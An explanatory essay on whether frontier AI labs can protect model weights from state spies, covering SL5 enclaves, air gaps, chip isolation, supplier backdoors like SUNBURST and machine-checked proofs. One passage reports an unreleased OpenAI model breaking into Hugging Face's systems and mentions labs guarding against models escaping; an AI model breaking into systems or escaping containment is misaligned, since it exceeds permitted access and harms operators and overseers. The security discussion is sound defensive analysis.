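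The labs probably do not think they could reliably stop a leading state, since it would be odd for a lab with SL4 security to promise protection only against non-state attackers. Their policies may still understate their real security, because a company has good reason not to announce that it can stop the SVR when any later theft would prove it wrong.

### Which of these defences do the labs have?

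The labs' public documents describe several measures that would make it harder to steal weights. OpenAI encrypts unreleased weights in storage and in transit, requires more than one person to approve access, and runs models in isolated environments that block outgoing connections by default. This default block is close to the firewall rule that would have stopped SUNBURST. In a May 2025 report on its ASL-3 protections, Anthropic listed controls on outgoing data among its security improvements. How much these controls help depends on how tightly they limit that data, and Anthropic withholds some details of its security to avoid helping attackers.

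Encryption does not fully protect the weights, because a computer has to decrypt them before it can run the model. An intruder who controls that computer may then be able to read them. To prevent this, the SL5 draft allows decryption only inside the AI chip, where the rest of the computer cannot access the weights. According to Thiergart and colleagues, current commercial chips do not fully provide this isolation. NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, for example, still depend on the computer's main processor for part of the protection.

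OpenAI tightened its security in August 2026 because it could not rule out that its upcoming model Astra had reached the company's "Critical" level for hacking, as it disclosed on 7 August in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI's main safety policy, the *Preparedness Framework*, requires safeguards during the development of a model at that level, even if the company never releases it. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the new controls included isolated test environments, restricted network access and stronger encryption of model weights.

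By then, another unreleased OpenAI model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI began rewriting its *Preparedness Framework* that month, according to the news site Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Measures that block an AI model's access to the internet can also block a spy's backdoor, so a lab that guards against models escaping also gets some protection against states.

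Anthropic has publicly gone furthest towards an air gap. *Previous goals* lists research projects that Anthropic considered at the start of the year, including one to have staff use its models only through an interface that never gives them the weights, even for research and training. Anthropic did not choose that project, but the proposal suggests that some staff were working with the weights directly at the time.

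Anthropic chose to try out, on a small scale, how its work would look under extreme security with isolated networks. By October 2026 it had built prototype environments and was measuring how much they slowed people down. It plans to run models in isolated environments "in the near future", but it did not test the matching physical security. Without that security, a visitor with a USB drive could defeat a lab's air-gapped network.

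Anthropic also aims to have complete, central records of its important AI development work by January 2027, and to use AI to search them for signs of theft or sabotage. Many federal agencies lacked records like these when they tried to work out what the SVR had done. Good logs alone would not stop any step of the Orion attack, but they could shorten the 262 days.

Anthropic's policy recommends that all developers have "centralized controls on third-party applications and software updates", which is its most relevant line on suppliers' software. Such controls would help a lab know what it runs and stop employees from installing unapproved software. They would not have stopped the backdoored Orion updates, because IT departments had deliberately installed Orion. Neither Anthropic's policy nor OpenAI's framework describes how the company would find a backdoor in a supplier's correctly signed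 update.

#### How firm are these plans?

Anthropic calls the items on its roadmap public goals rather than hard commitments. The blogger thezvi argues in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that this leaves the company with almost no meaningful commitments about releasing models, because Anthropic promises only to make a good argument for safety and decides for itself what counts as one.

Anthropic can change its security goals, but outsiders can see when it does and what reason it gives. In May 2026, ten days before the first phase of its isolated-network project was due, the company moved the deadline to the end of September so that it could work on more basic security improvements. It published a record of the change and says it met the new date.

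### Is security against states feasible?

In May 2026, Anthropic wrote that early discussions had left it "skeptical" that isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years. It has since built prototypes, which show that some of the work can be done behind an air gap but not that a whole company could operate that way.

**Enclaves would slow research.** Researchers are used to writing a few lines of code, running them on a model and trying again. In an enclave, they would have to test and sign the code first. Large training projects could suffer more. Labs may want to spread one training run over several data centres, which have to exchange huge amounts of data during the run. Under the draft, enclaves could exchange this data only within their bandwidth limits or on physical drives. Thiergart and colleagues concede that this may make such training infeasible. The only alternative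 they offer is speculative, with couriers carrying the data once a day.

A lab that accepted these delays alone might fall behind its competitors. Anthropic gave a similar reason for weakening its own policy in February 2026. It had promised to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place, but according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company now expects that a pause by one lab would let less careful developers take the lead.

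Labs depend on their suppliers for some defences. A lab cannot add security features to a chip after the manufacturer has finished designing it, and chip design takes years. A lab that rents its computers also needs the cloud company to rebuild its facilities, because the draft requires rooms with continuous walls, floors and ceilings, shielding against radio signals, and interlocking doors that let people through one at a time.

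The draft relies on careful vetting of staff, but private companies cannot investigate people as thoroughly as governments can. Thiergart and colleagues are not sure that private vetting would be good enough. Good vetting matters more once a lab has an air gap, because recruiting an insider then becomes one of the best ways to steal the weights.

The SL5 Task Force's answer to most of this is that labs should prepare for SL5 now and decide later whether to adopt it. It wants them to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch to it within six months of deciding to. Labs would start early on the buildings and chips, which take years, and delay the restrictions that slow daily work until they had a model that needed them. The target dates roughly match RAND's 2024 estimate.

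Governments could help with the parts that companies cannot do alone. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national effort to reach SL5. The Task Force also plans prototypes and joint research with government agencies such as DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*. A shared programme would also weaken the objection about competition, since a lab loses less by slowing down if its rivals do the same. Anthropic has already promised to match its competitors' protections if every competitor with highly capable models can show that its own protections are strong.

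The competition argument is also flawed, because moving faster than a foreign rival is of little use to a lab if that rival's government can steal the result. Labs also sometimes accept delays for security. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that in August 2026 OpenAI paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error, while it strengthened its controls. However, this was soon after one of its own models had caused an embarrassing incident, and the company might be less willing to pause over the risk of spying that nobody has detected.

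#### Could proofs replace trust in suppliers?

Labs may also need to trust their software less if they can prove more about it. A machine-checked proof is a mathematical argument that a program has a certain property, with each step verified by a computer. It might show that no input can make the program write outside its own memory. Specialists used to need years to prove such things about even a small operating system, but AI models can now write many of these proofs, so they take much less human work.

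Proofs would be most useful for the small programs that an enclave depends on, such as the one that controls what crosses its boundary. If nobody can break into that program, the bandwidth limit holds whatever happens inside the enclave. Proving useful things about Orion's millions of lines of code would be far harder.

A proof also covers only the property someone thought to state. A proof that Orion never misused memory would not have ruled out SUNBURST, which needed no memory error, but a proof that Orion contacted only approved addresses would have, provided the proof covered the finished program. SolarWinds' stored source code was clean, so a proof about that code could have been correct even though the shipped program contained the backdoor.

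The most serious problem may be timing. Anthropic considers it plausible that AI will fully automate or dramatically speed up the work of large research teams as soon as early 2027. Thiergart and colleagues designed SL5 for this situation, but their target date for having it ready is one to two years later. If both dates are right, labs will have models worth a top-priority state operation before they have security designed to stop one.
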